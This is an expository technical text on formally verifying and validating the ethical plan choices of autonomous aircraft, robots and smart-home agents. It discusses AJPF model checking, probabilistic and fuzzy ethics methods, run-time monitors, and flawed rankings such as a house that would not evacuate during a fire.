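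Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, use the probabilities themselves. They point out that earlier methods for ranking plans, including the 2013 one, assume that each action's outcome is certain. They instead follow the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who suggested judging a decision by how it would look in hindsight from each of its possible outcomes. A bad outcome counts against a decision only if another option was foreseeably better.

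The method asks two questions about each possible outcome of a plan. Did another plan have an outcome that was better by some moral theory? And did that other plan also have better prospects, by the same theory, when the agent made the decision? If both answers are yes, the other plan's outcome "attacks" this one. The plan's total is

N(p) = Σ P(h) × attacks(h)

where P(h) is the probability of outcome h and attacks(h) is the number of attacks on it. The agent picks the plan with the lowest total.

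Suppose the two landings are compared first on the expected number of collisions with people. If the aircraft lands in the field and hits someone, that outcome is attacked once because the road was foreseeably better, and the field scores 0.9. If it lands on the road and hits someone, there is no attack because the field was foreseeably worse. Damage to the road doesn't lead to an attack either, because the road is better on a more important measure. The road therefore scores 0 and is chosen.

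Kolker and colleagues also allow absolute theories, under which any chance of breaking a rule counts as breaking it. If the developer treated collisions with people this way, the road and the field would tie on that measure, as they do in Ethan.

Kolker and colleagues tested their planner on a dilemma from the literature. Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin, could steal some from his neighbour Carla, who might then need it herself. When both lives had equal priority, the planner had Hal steal the insulin. The total was 0.109 rather than zero, probably because Hal might steal it and die anyway. Adding an absolute rule against stealing, with the same priority, raised the total to 0.237 but did not change the decision. When Carla's life had strict priority, Hal had to wait at home.

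These runs took between 52 and 77 milliseconds on a laptop, for a problem with only 286 combinations of state and time. Kolker and colleagues expect time and memory to grow exponentially with problem size, and they recommend the method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. A collision-avoidance system would probably have to restrict the method to a few short plans.

The method is also harder to verify than Ethan's. AJPF can try every combination of yes/no annotations but not every probability, which is partly why Bremner and colleagues dropped the numerical score used in an earlier version of their robot. A proof would have to use bands of probability or a mathematical argument about the formula. Someone would also have to show that the probabilities are accurate, and good statistics are unlikely to exist for an emergency that nobody foresaw.

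### Degrees of harm

Probability does not capture how bad a harm is. To Ethan, a scratched wing is the same violation as a wrecked aircraft.

*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) uses fuzzy logic to represent degree, so a statement can be partly true. A patient's illness might count as "severe" to degree 0.9. That number is a measure of how well the word fits, not a 90% chance that the illness is severe.

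In the example, a care robot's patient refuses medication. The robot rates the severity of the illness and the patient's mental state from 0 to 10, and rules turn these ratings into a level of risk. The robot accepts the refusal if the risk is low, tries again later if it is medium, and tries again at once if it is high.

Each rule also has a certainty factor. Suppose the illness is severe to degree 0.9 and the patient's mental state is bad to degree 0.8. The rule for high risk takes the smaller number and multiplies it by the rule's certainty, 0.9:

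min(0.9, 0.8) × 0.9 = 0.72

Dyoub and Lisi verify the rules by converting them into a Petri net, a diagram of how one conclusion leads to the next. Searching the diagram can reveal missing, contradictory, circular or redundant rules. They then compare the rules with a reference set from medical experts. The result above passes because the experts required more than 0.7. In another case, the rules support trying again later only to degree 0.64, which fails the same test. The comparison also showed that the original rules left out the long-term consequences of missing the medication.

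These checks would suit a planner that produces annotations. A search for missing rules might reveal that no rule predicts harm to animals. But a complete and consistent set of rules can still give wrong risk estimates, and checking for agreement with experts covers only a few cases, whereas AJPF's search covers every input. Dyoub and Lisi have so far implemented only the part that calculates risk.

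### Labels from a trained model

A language model could label plans that nobody has written rules for. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, designed a governor of this kind for robot arms. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable actions. The governor gives the model a written description of the arm's next task and calculates a risk score:

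R = 0.6 p + 0.2 (1 − m) + 0.2 v

Here p is the model's probability that the task is unsafe, m is the higher of its two probabilities (safe and unsafe), and v is the variance of the two. If R is below a threshold, the arm carries out the task. Otherwise, it moves to a safe position.

Under this formula, R cannot exceed 0.7 even if the model gives a 100% probability that a task is unsafe. If a developer set the threshold at 0.75, the governor would never intervene.

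On test descriptions, the model correctly labelled 1,173 acceptable actions and 866 unacceptable ones. It wrongly flagged 324 acceptable actions and missed 419 unacceptable ones, almost a third of all the unacceptable actions. With that many misses, the governor is not the conservative safety filter the researchers describe. During training, the model's error on new examples rose while its error on the training examples fell, a sign that it was memorising them. A larger model would probably do much better.

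Because the governor reads only text, even a better model would give "move the knife to the tray" the same score whether or not someone's hand was on the tray. The researchers intend the governor to assess the purpose of a task and leave physical hazards to other safety systems. They have tested it on simulated task descriptions and plan to run trials with real robots.

The paper says it will provide formal conditions for safe behaviour but proves none, and it leaves formal analysis of the control system to future work. A model checker could easily prove that the arm moves to its safe position whenever R reaches the threshold, but that proof would also hold for the 419 actions that the model missed.

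## Proving that the agent picks the least bad plan

Even with accurate annotations, an agent can pick the wrong plan if its program has a mistake. The comparison might run in the wrong direction, for example, or the agent might lose track of which plans it has tried. Dennis and colleagues used the model checker AJPF to look for such mistakes in the 2013 prototype's handling of the erratic intruder scenario.

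### How AJPF runs the program

An interpreter written in Java runs an Ethan program by reading its plans and working through the reasoning cycle. AJPF runs this interpreter on its modified virtual machine, which can return to an earlier point in a run and continue differently. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, point out that AJPF checks the agent before it goes into operation, so the check does not slow the agent down.

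The different branches come from a *verification environment*, Java code that stands in for the sensors. Whenever the agent looks for new information, this code draws random yes/no values and turns them into beliefs. AJPF tries both values of each. In an example from Dennis's 2021 talk, a robot may perceive an obstacle, a path, both or neither, so AJPF checks its decision in all four cases.

In the properties that AJPF checks, a time operator cannot go inside the belief operator B, so AJPF can check whether the agent always believes its brakes work, but not whether the agent believes they will always work.

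### Extra beliefs for the proof

AJPF's property language can refer to an agent's beliefs but has no terms for ethics. Dennis and colleagues therefore made Ethan store the relevant information as beliefs while it runs:

| Belief | Meaning |
|---|---|
| applicable(p) | Plan p fits the goal and the situation |
| already_tried(p) | The agent has already used p for this goal |
| ethics_of(p, φ) | Plan p may violate concern φ |
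| concern(φ) | The plan the agent has selected may violate φ |

They also wrote rules that let the agent deduce more from these entries. The most important one deduces others_violate(L), the belief that every untried plan may violate at least one concern in the list L. The agent looks for an untried plan that violates nothing on the list and concludes others_violate(L) if it finds none, so the belief is also true when there are no untried plans left.

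Dennis and colleagues considered this arrangement undesirable, because beliefs that exist only for verification could change how the program behaves. They would have needed a richer property language to avoid it. A manufacturer could remove the extra beliefs before delivery, but leaving them in seems safer, because removing them would make the delivered program differ from the one that AJPF had checked.

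### The four properties

The properties refer to the intruder scenario's concerns by number:

- φ₁: breaking the turn-right rule (rank 2)
- φ₂: breaking the 500-foot rule (rank 2)
- φ₃: colliding with objects on the ground (rank 3)
- φ₄: colliding with aircraft (rank 4)

Dennis and colleagues verified one property for each:

□(B concern(φ₁) → B others_violate([φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, φ₄]))

□(B concern(φ₂) → B others_violate([φ₂, φ₃, φ₄]))

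□(B concern(φ₃) → B others_violate([φ₃, φ₄]))

□(B concern(φ₄) → B others_violate([φ₄]))

According to the property for φ₃, for example, if the agent selects a plan that might hit an object on the ground, every untried plan might hit an object on the ground or an aircraft. The other properties have the same form. If the selected plan might violate a concern, every untried plan might violate that concern or one further down the list.

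In the model, the intruder could appear or disappear at any point, so any of the planner's three plans could succeed or fail. AJPF explored 54 states to prove each property, which took 21 to 25 seconds on an iMac with a 3.06 GHz processor and 4 GB of memory.

Those 54 states contain few distinct ethical decisions. The planner always returned the same plans with the same annotations, and no two plans tied. A correct agent therefore always tries the left turn, then the return to base, then the emergency landing. The branches differ mainly in how far down this list the agent gets before the intruder disappears.

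The property for φ₂ is also slightly too strict because its list leaves out φ₁, which has the same rank. If one plan broke only the 500-foot rule and another broke only the turn-right rule, they would tie and the agent could choose either, but choosing the first would violate the property. No such pair of plans exists in the published scenario, but a developer who reuses the formulas should put every concern of equal rank on the list.

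### A wrong choice that passes

Suppose the left turn has failed, and a programming error makes the agent choose the emergency landing over the return to base. The landing's violation counts for ranks 4, 3 and 2 are (1, 1, 1), and those for returning to base are (1, 0, 0). The agent has clearly made the wrong choice, but it satisfies all four properties:

| Property | Does the emergency landing violate this concern? | What the property requires of the return to base | Result |
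|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁ | No | Nothing | Holds |
| φ₂ | Yes | It violates φ₂, φ₃ or φ₄ | Holds, because of φ₄ |
| φ₃ | Yes | It violates φ₃ or φ₄ | Holds, because of φ₄ |
| φ₄ | Yes | It violates φ₄ | Holds |

If the emergency landing also fails, the agent returns to base. It then has no untried plans, so the properties hold automatically. This faulty agent would therefore pass every check in AJPF.

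The four properties do not rule out the error because they compare only the worst violation of each plan. Together, they establish that no untried plan has a less serious worst violation than the selected one. The plan order must also rank plans whose worst violations are equally bad, which they do not cover.

Whether the gap matters depends on the scenario. In the brake failure, the worst violations of the three routes have ranks 2, 3 and 4, so properties of this kind would be enough to identify the left turn. In the fuel shortage, landing on the road and landing among the power lines both have a worst violation of rank 4, so an agent that chose the power lines would still satisfy the properties.

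Dennis and colleagues write that "further similar properties" can establish that the agent always chooses the most ethical option, but they do not give any. They state in their summary that the prototype acts unethically only if its other options are even less ethical. The four published formulas are necessary for that claim but do not prove it.

### A property that catches the error

The existing beliefs are enough to write a formula that rules out this particular mistake:

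□((B concern(φ₃) ∧ B concern(φ₄)) → B others_violate([φ₃]))

The formula requires that if the selected plan risks hitting both an aircraft and an object on the ground, every untried plan must also risk hitting an object on the ground. Returning to base carries no such risk, so the faulty agent violates the formula. AJPF would return the sequence of right turn, left turn and emergency landing as a counterexample. A correct agent satisfies the formula because it attempts the emergency landing only when no other plan is left.

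This formula would still miss plans that tie at ranks 4 and 3 and differ at rank 2. A general property has to use the whole plan order. Let p be the selected plan, and let n_i(p) be the number of concerns of rank i that it may violate. A developer could add a belief called betterPlan, with a rule that makes it true whenever there is an untried plan q and a rank i such that

n_i(q) < n_i(p), and n_j(q) = n_j(p) for every rank j above i

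The property is then simply

□¬B betterPlan

The check requires that the agent never believe it has passed over a better plan. In the faulty run, q is the return to base. It ties with the emergency landing at rank 4 and has fewer violations at rank 3, so betterPlan becomes true and the check fails.

The developer should write this rule separately from the code that the agent uses to choose. If both used the same comparison and it was reversed, the agent would choose the worst plan and that plan would still pass the check. The agent also has to update its records of the selected plan and the tried plans together. Otherwise, AJPF might test the property between the two updates and report a fault that does not exist.

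An if-then property can also hold because the "if" part never happens. An agent that never recorded a concern would satisfy all four published formulas. To rule this out, an assessor can use AJPF to try to prove □¬B concern(φ₄), which means the agent never selects a plan that might hit an aircraft. This proof should fail, and the counterexample will show a run in which the agent selects such a plan. If the proof succeeds, the search has never reached the decision that the φ₄ property is about.

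### Three ways to branch the search

A stronger property is of little use if AJPF only tests it on the same three plans. Dennis's 2021 talk lists three ways to vary the aircraft example. The last column of the table below gives the number of cases for three plans and four concerns.

| What varies | What stays the same | What AJPF checked | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each plan succeeds | The plans and their annotations | The agent always selects the least unethical plan | 4 |
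| Which plans are available | The annotation of each plan | The aircraft lands on a road only if no field is available | 8 |
| The annotations | The number of plans | The agent always selects the least unethical plan | 4,096 |

Varying which plans succeed is a good test of the agent's memory, since the agent has to notice that a plan has failed and avoid repeating it. There are only four cases because a correct agent tries the plans in a fixed order and stops at the first one that succeeds, if any does. The agent never has to choose between, say, just the left turn and the emergency landing.

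Varying which plans are available covers every such subset. It can also produce results that people can understand without having seen the ranks. For example, one result might be that an aircraft lands on a road only when it has no field to land in, and a pilot can judge whether that is right.

Varying the annotations is the most thorough test of the comparison itself. The plans have no names or descriptions, and AJPF tries every combination of concerns that they might violate. Some combinations could never occur in flight, but a successful proof still covers all those that could. If the proof fails, someone has to work out whether the counterexample could really happen.

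### How quickly the search grows

With n plans and m concerns, the planner has to answer mn yes/no questions, one for each concern and each plan. The number of possible sets of annotations is therefore

2^(mn)

Three plans and four concerns give 2¹², or 4,096, combinations. Four plans and four concerns give 65,536, the number that AJPF explored for the consequence engine in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*. Four plans and six concerns give about 16.8 million, and a fifth plan would multiply that by 64.

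If each set took 0.4 seconds, the time per state in the 2013 check, the search would take about 27 minutes for 4,096 sets and 78 days for 16.8 million. These estimates are rough because a modern computer is faster, but each set would probably need several states. Dennis and Fisher described AJPF as "relatively slow" when they introduced it.

If the order of the plans does not affect the agent's choice, AJPF needs to check only one ordering of each set. This reduces 4,096 cases to 816, and 16.8 million to 766,480. However, a faulty comparison can make the choice depend on the order, as in the example where three plans beat one another in a cycle. A developer who checked only one ordering per set without first proving that the order was irrelevant could miss that fault.

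### A proof for any number of plans

A deductive proof derives its result from general rules, so it does not have to check each case. Suppose the agent reads through its list of plans and always keeps the better of the plan it has kept so far and the next one. The proof must show that after k plans, the kept plan is at least as good as each of the first k.

1. After one plan, the claim is true because there is nothing else to compare.
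2. Suppose it is true after k plans, and the next plan beats the one the agent has kept. The agent switches. The new plan is better than the old one, which was at least as good as all the earlier ones, so by transitivity the new plan is at least as good as all of them too.
3. Suppose instead that the next plan does not beat the one the agent has kept. The agent keeps its plan. Since any two plans are comparable, the kept plan is at least as good as the new one.

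The claim therefore holds to the end of the list, however long it is. The proof requires the plan order to be total and transitive, as the count order is. The informal summary from Dennis's talk can produce cycles, so the proof would fail at step 2 if it used that ordering.

This argument can also greatly reduce the computation needed for model checking. AJPF would only have to check that the program compares any two plans correctly, which for six concerns means 4,096 cases, however many plans the agent has. The developer would still have to show that the program goes through the list in this way.

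Researchers have begun to build tools for such proofs about BDI agents. Wright, Dennis and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of BDI Agents*, model an agent's beliefs, plans and rules in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which is a program that helps people write proofs and checks every step. They use *Hoare logic*, which describes a piece of a program by what is true before and after it runs. In that style, step 2 and step 3 together become

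{best of the first k} examine the next plan {best of the first k + 1}

Wright and colleagues tested their model on a robot that inspects nuclear sites. They proved that certain conditions always hold and also found bugs in the robot's behaviour.

Their model uses Z-Machines, a notation that describes a system by its possible states, its starting state and the operations that move it from one state to another. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) explains that Z-Machines can handle real numbers as well as sets and lists. In principle, a proof could therefore cover every probability a planner might output, which AJPF's search could not do.

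The model would need to be extended to represent the intruder scenario. According to Xu, Rivière and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding BDI Syntax with Theories in Event-B*, it covers a simple language in which plans contain only actions, whereas Ethan's plan for reacting to an intruder also adopts a new goal, to avoid a collision. Xu and colleagues have encoded the grammar of a fuller language that allows goals inside plans, but not yet its reasoning cycle.

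They can already check some safety conditions, though. In their example, a rover must never run out of power. The proof failed at first because one plan's guard let the rover move unless its battery was empty, so it could set off on a low battery and drain it. When they changed the guard to require a high battery, the proof succeeded.

Jensen (2022), in *Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents*, built another framework in Isabelle/HOL for agents written in the GOAL language. The framework takes about 2,400 lines, and the proof for one simple example program takes another 1,100. It assumes that only the agent itself can change its beliefs and goals. An aircraft agent constantly gets new beliefs from its sensors, so verifying one would require dropping this assumption.

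Jensen considered the main drawback of a proof assistant to be the expert knowledge needed to use it. Better automation can reduce that problem, but these proofs also concern a model of the agent, so someone has to show that the model matches the program on the aircraft. AJPF avoids this weakness. It would be sensible to combine a deductive proof of the plan order for any number of plans with an AJPF check that the real program follows that order in a few hundred or thousand cases.

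### What the proof assumes

Whichever method the developer uses, the guarantee depends on several assumptions:

| Assumption | How it can fail | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's beliefs are true | A sensor misses an intruder | Sensor tests in flight |
| The annotations are correct | The planner overlooks people in a field | Comparison of predictions with real and simulated outcomes |
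| The environment model covers everything that can happen | A route arrives after the agent has given up waiting | A monitor that compares real events with the model |
| The interpreter works the same way in flight | The aircraft's own virtual machine has a fault | Tests on the aircraft's computer |

A gap in the environment model, unlike false beliefs or wrong annotations, can undermine the proof itself, because the agent may reach a state that AJPF never explored. In that state, it might pick a plan that is wrong even by its own ranking and beliefs.

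A developer can reduce this risk by letting every input occur at any time, but the search then takes longer. The developer can safely exclude impossible combinations, as Bremner and colleagues did, but excluding an event because it seems unlikely is riskier. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, calls the difference between such a model and the real world the "reality gap".

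AJPF runs the interpreter along with the agent's plans, so it would detect a fault in the reasoning cycle that made the agent select a worse plan. It cannot detect faults in the virtual machine, operating system or processor that the aircraft uses in flight, because the check runs on different ones.

### Monitoring the assumptions in flight

A run-time monitor is a program that checks a system while it runs and reports any violation of a stated rule. In *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) use one to detect when the real environment no longer matches the model that a proof relies on.

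They describe the environment with a *trace expression*, a pattern that defines which sequences of events can occur. For example, a developer might assume that the aircraft's route planner answers each request before the agent sends another. The pattern would allow "request, route, request, route" but not two requests in a row. The developer generates a verification environment from this pattern, so that AJPF explores only the permitted sequences. The monitor is generated from the same pattern. If it detects two requests with no route between them, the aircraft is in a situation that the proof does not cover.

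Using one pattern for both purposes is important because a monitor written separately might accept a sequence that AJPF had never explored. *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (2018) explains that the researchers chose trace expressions because they can describe more than the usual temporal logic can. Unlike temporal logic, a trace expression can require any number of requests to be followed by the same number of replies. A longer paper by Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (2021), applies the method to a car's cruise control and a simulation of the Mars rover Curiosity.

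An alarm means the proof no longer applies, but the agent's next choice may still be correct. *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* suggests that the system should then reassess whether it is safe. An aircraft on a collision course would have little time for this, but it could continue with its chosen plan, alert the remote pilot and record the event.

Monitors can also find some wrong annotations. If the planner did not list the 500-foot rule for a landing and the aircraft passed within 500 feet of a building, a monitor could report the mismatch. The report would come too late for that landing, but the manufacturer could use it to correct the planner for the whole fleet. However, a monitor that uses the same camera as the planner will miss the same people in a field.

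### Safe-ROS

In another kind of monitoring, the monitor itself is a verified agent that can take control. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, built one for a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear waste stores. Ordinary navigation software drives the robot. A separate agent, written in Gwendolen, reads a laser scanner and must stop the robot immediately if an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. Its only plan is to send the stop command and then record the belief that the robot has stopped.

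AJPF proved this property:

□(B too_close → ◇B stopped)

This property is weaker than the requirement in two ways. It uses "eventually" where the requirement has "immediately", because AJPF cannot express deadlines. The agent also adds the belief "stopped" itself as soon as it sends the command, so it would believe that the robot had stopped even if the wheels were still turning. A better design would take this belief from a wheel sensor. The proof would then need to assume explicitly that the brakes work, which a monitor could check.

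The property may also have held only because it was never tested. The printed verification environment randomly supplies the belief "stopped" but never "too_close", so the agent never receives that alert during the search unless another part of the code supplies it. Checking □¬B too_close in AJPF would show whether the alert ever arrives.

Benjumea and colleagues also verified the component that lets the agent override the navigation software. They rewrote its logic in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool, and proved that the component sends a speed of zero whenever there is a stop request and otherwise passes on the navigation software's commands unchanged. In the Dafny version, a stop request lasts until another message cancels it. But the paper says the robot resumes when stop signals no longer arrive, so the proof may not match the running program exactly.

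In laboratory tests, the researchers moved obstacles into the robot's path, and it stopped every time one came within the threshold. These tests provide evidence about physical movement, which the proof does not cover. But the monitor and the navigation software shared one laser scanner, so a scanner fault could disable both. Benjumea and colleagues also warn that stopping is not always safe, for example when the robot is beside a hazard.

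### What the evidence is worth to a certifier

Certification is a legal assessment, not a scientific one, as Fisher and colleagues stress. An independent body decides whether a system complies with regulations, so the manufacturer needs a requirement that the regulator accepts as well as a proof. Dennis and colleagues suggest the requirement that an unmanned aircraft "will never choose to do something dangerous unless it has no other option". The proof covers only the choice between plans, so the assessor would need separate evidence about the ranks and the planner.

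The proof is most valuable for decisions that are too rare to test in flight. If an aircraft needed its ethical layer once in 10,000 flight hours, a fleet that flew 50,000 hours would produce about five examples, far too few to show that the agent chooses well. AJPF can check thousands of such choices before the first flight.

Records from run-time monitors can also be used to estimate how often alarms occur. If a monitor raises no alarm in 10,000 hours, and alarms occur at a constant average rate, an assessor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 3,300 hours. This is reasonable evidence about ordinary flight but much weaker evidence about emergencies, when the aircraft is most likely to meet something that the model left out. Schirmer (2026) shows how developers can derive monitors for unmanned aircraft from aviation safety documents, which should at least make it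 easier for a regulator to see why each monitor is there.

Simulation can fill some of the remaining gaps. Luckcuck cites a study in which researchers could reproduce all but one of 33 bugs from a robot's field test in a crude simulator. When a proof, a simulation and a physical test measure the same thing, their results should agree. In *Corroborative V&V for Autonomous Systems*, Abeywickrama, Bishop and colleagues (2025) present a tool they built to compare such results and flag outliers. For an inspection robot, they compared nine measurements from a model checker with those from a simulation.

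Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, verify the decision-making agent on its own, because methods that model the agent's decisions and the continuous control system together work poorly when the decisions are complex. This also means the manufacturer can replace the autopilot without repeating the proof about plan selection, as long as the agent receives the same kinds of alerts, but has to run the check again if it changes the agent's plans or ranks.

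An assessor can also run the check, and should try it on a program with a deliberate fault, such as the agent that prefers the emergency landing to returning to base. If AJPF passes that agent, the manufacturer's properties are too weak to show that the real agent picks the least bad plan.

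## Checking that the ranking is the right one

A proof that an agent follows its ranking would hold even if the ranking were absurd. The 2013 paper contains an accidental example, the brake-failure code in which Dennis and colleagues reversed the ranks, probably through a slip in print. If the agent treats higher ranks as worse, the printed code gives these results:

| Route | Ranks violated, from the text | Ranks violated, from the code | Counts from the code, ranks 4 to 1 |
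|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left, over the runway lights | 2, 1 | 4, 3 | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| Turn right, towards the member of staff | 3, 1 | 4, 2 | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| Continue, towards the manned aircraft | 4 | 1 | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

The agent would prefer driving straight on to turning right, and would turn left only as a last resort, which is the reverse of the intended order. AJPF could still prove □¬B betterPlan, the property that the agent never passes over a better plan, because the rule for "better" uses the same reversed ranks.

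A developer can catch this mistake by writing a property from the original policy document instead of taking the ranks from the code. In the intended policy nothing is worse than hitting a manned aircraft, so one such property is

□(B concern(mannedAircraft) → B others_violate([mannedAircraft]))

The agent may select a plan that risks hitting the manned aircraft only if every untried plan carries the same risk. The agent with reversed ranks fails this check, because neither turn carries that risk. But the check only compares two copies of a ranking, so if the people who wrote the policy misjudged the harms, both copies contain the same mistake.

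A ranking is easy to reverse by mistake. When Dennis and Fisher restated the definition of a policy in 2024, they wrote f₄ > f₃ to mean that violating f₄ is *less* unethical than violating f₃. A programmer who read the sign in the usual way would enter the whole list in reverse order.

### Testing the ranking with scenarios

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system was built correctly, from validation, which checks that it was the correct system to build. Dennis and Fisher divide the properties worth checking in ethical reasoning along similar lines. Some properties show that the program implements its ethical theory correctly, usually by always choosing the least unethical option. Others use specific scenarios to show that the developer has identified the correct rules. Their proof about the robot that follows Asimov's laws covered only the first kind, and they point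 out that it did not check whether those laws matched anyone's values.

Their example of a scenario check is an emergency landing. The policy consists of the four formal concerns (people, animals, the aircraft and property, from worst to least bad), and there are four possible plans:

| Landing site | Concern violated |
|---|---|
| Empty field | None |
| Empty public road | Property |
| Field with power lines | Property |
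| Field with people | People |

AJPF tried every combination of available plans, 15 of which contain at least one plan. Dennis and Fisher checked, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only if no empty field is available.

However, that property does not test the ranking. Landing in the empty field violates nothing, so the agent would choose it under any ranking, including a reversed one. A more useful property is that the aircraft lands among people only if it has nowhere else to land. With reversed ranks, the agent would choose the field with people in four of the 15 combinations, and in three of those it would have another option. AJPF would return one of the three as a counterexample.

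Even this formal property tests only whether harming people ranks as worse than damaging property. That is just one of the six pairs formed by the four concerns, because no plan in the scenario harms animals or damages the aircraft. The brake-failure scenario is not much more demanding. Five of the 24 possible strict orders of its four concerns lead to the left turn, including one that ranks damage to the unmanned aircraft as worse than hitting a person on the ground.

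An assessor can test the order more thoroughly with small invented cases. In each case, the agent has two plans, and each plan violates one of two neighbouring concerns in the ranking. For the emergency landing, three cases are enough:

- harming people or harming animals
- harming animals or damaging the aircraft
- damaging the aircraft or damaging property

If the agent's comparison is total and transitive, these three choices determine the order of all four concerns. They can also prompt a useful debate, because the brake-failure policy would lead to the opposite choice in the last case and someone would have to explain why.

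In the 2021 talk, Dennis also listed "sanity checking" properties, which cover overriding safety concerns and legal constraints. These should hold in every scenario, so an assessor does not have to think of the right one.

### The smart home that would not evacuate

It might seem simpler to show the ranking to the people it affects and ask them to approve it. Dennis and Fisher argue that this is not enough, using a fault from their own work. With other researchers, they had built Juno, a BDI agent that checks its actions against a chosen ethical theory. They describe it in a paper by Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021). One version of Juno ran a smart home and followed the *principle of double effect*, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. An action is permissible only if it meets five conditions:

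1. The action is not bad in itself.
2. None of its intended consequences is bad.
3. At least one intended consequence is good.
4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one.
5. The good consequences outweigh the bad ones.

In the example, there is a fire at night. The house can turn on the lights, tell people to evacuate, do both or do neither. Keeping the lights on is valued at −1, because it uses electricity, and people being safe is valued at 10. People can leave only if they can see, and at night they can see only if the lights are on.

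Turning on the lights and evacuating has a total value of 10 − 1 = 9, so it meets the last condition, but it fails the fourth because the lights are a bad consequence that is a means to a good one. The program tests whether one consequence is a means to another by removing the first from the model and working out what would then happen. Without the lights, nobody can see, so nobody leaves and nobody is safe. The principle therefore forbids the evacuation, and would still forbid it if the harm were 0.001 instead of 1, because the fourth condition ignores the size of the harm.

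No other option is permissible either. Evacuating in the dark saves nobody, and turning on the lights without evacuating anyone only uses electricity. When Juno finds no permissible action, it does nothing, so the people stay in the burning house.

The model also breaks the second condition as printed, because it lists having the lights on as an intended consequence of switching them on. In the version from Dennis's talk, leaving the house also has a value of −1. Leaving is a means to safety, so a strict reading of the principle would forbid an evacuation even in daylight.

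Stakeholders could easily have approved this model. It is reasonable to count electricity as a small cost and safety as a large benefit, and many people would agree that one should not use harm as a means to good. The fault appears only when someone combines these judgements and follows the chain from the lights to the exit. Dennis and Fisher did not notice it when they wrote the example, and they think many people would have missed it even if the developer had translated the model into everyday language.

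Translating the verified properties into natural language would probably help more. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest this so that people without formal training can compare the properties with the system's requirements. For example, few people would approve the property "if there is a fire at night, the house does not evacuate".

Expert reviews can find faults that a model checker cannot discover from the rules alone, such as missing rules. For *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), academic experts assessed a care robot's social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules, including whether any were missing. One expert proposed using two complementary rules to give the user more autonomy. The experts had backgrounds in fields such as logic, formal verification and software engineering, so a manufacturer would also need to ask patients and care workers.

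The researchers who built Juno could not agree on how to repair the smart home. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a further consequence of the lights being on. Having the lights on would then have a value of 0, and using electricity a value of −1. If the program removed electricity use from the model, people could still see and leave, so the harm would be a side effect rather than a means. The total would still be 9, and the evacuation could go ahead.

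This repair divides one event into two without changing anyone's values, which suggests that the principle is very sensitive to how a developer describes the world. Ethan would not have this problem, because it does not check whether a harm is a means. Wasting electricity would be a low-ranked concern and leaving people in a fire a high-ranked one, so the agent would turn on the lights and evacuate.

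### Policies that change with context

A ranking that is right in one context may be wrong in another. Juno starts with a default set of values and changes some of them when a condition is true. In the smart home, for example, being able to see has a value of 10 by default but 0 at night, when people are normally asleep. Juno also removes the small penalty for leaving the house if there is a fire.

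Several contexts can apply at once, so in each reasoning cycle Juno returns to the default values and reapplies every relevant change. The order of the changes could affect the result, so Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues require the contexts to be *consistent*. If two contexts can occur together and both change the same value, they must set it to the same number.

AJPF then explores every combination of contexts and every sequence in which they can change. The researchers used it to check this safety property:

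□(B fire → ◇D evacuate)

Here D means that the agent has attempted the action. The property is that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually tries to evacuate the house. AJPF proved this for two versions of Juno. The utilitarian version chooses the action with the highest total value. The Kantian version follows Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody should be used merely as a means. It rejects any action that affects a person as a means to a goal unless the goal also benefits that person.

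These two versions behave differently in less urgent situations. If the children are noisy and a parent wants to watch television, the utilitarian house turns on the games console to keep them quiet, but the Kantian house does not, because the children gain nothing from the parent's programme. If the parent wants to wrap Christmas presents, both versions turn on the console. A family could reasonably prefer either version, and the proof about fires would hold for both.

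Consistent policies do not always combine into a sensible one. Ethan's intruder and low-fuel policies are consistent in Juno's sense, because they rank the two concerns they share the same way. Yet an agent that merged them would treat a mid-air collision and a damaged road as equally bad. To expose this, the developer would need a scenario in which the agent must choose between the two.

People may also change a policy after delivery. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues note that trial and error may be good enough for some changes but not for those that affect safety. If a change breaks a safety property, a counterexample can show the user a situation in which the system would now behave badly. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a system that learns its users' values could check itself against standard scenarios and warn of any preference that seems to conflict with ordinary ethics. An aircraft should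 run this check on the ground, since AJPF is too slow to use in an emergency.

### How hard it is to judge a plan

How hard it is to check a plan depends heavily on the ethical principle. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) analyses six principles and illustrates them with two versions of the trolley problem. In both, a runaway tram is about to kill five people. In one, a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the other, the only way to stop the tram is to push a big man off a footbridge into its path.

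| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Pull the lever? | Push the man? | Difficulty of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | None of its actions is bad in itself | Yes | No | Polynomial time |
| Utilitarianism | No reachable outcome is better overall | Yes | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimov's first law | No other plan avoids any of the harm in its outcome | No | No | PSPACE-complete |
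| Do no harm | Skipping some of its actions would not avoid any of that harm | No | No | co-NP-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | No harm is a means to the goal | Yes | No | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | It meets all five conditions | Yes | No | co-NP-complete |
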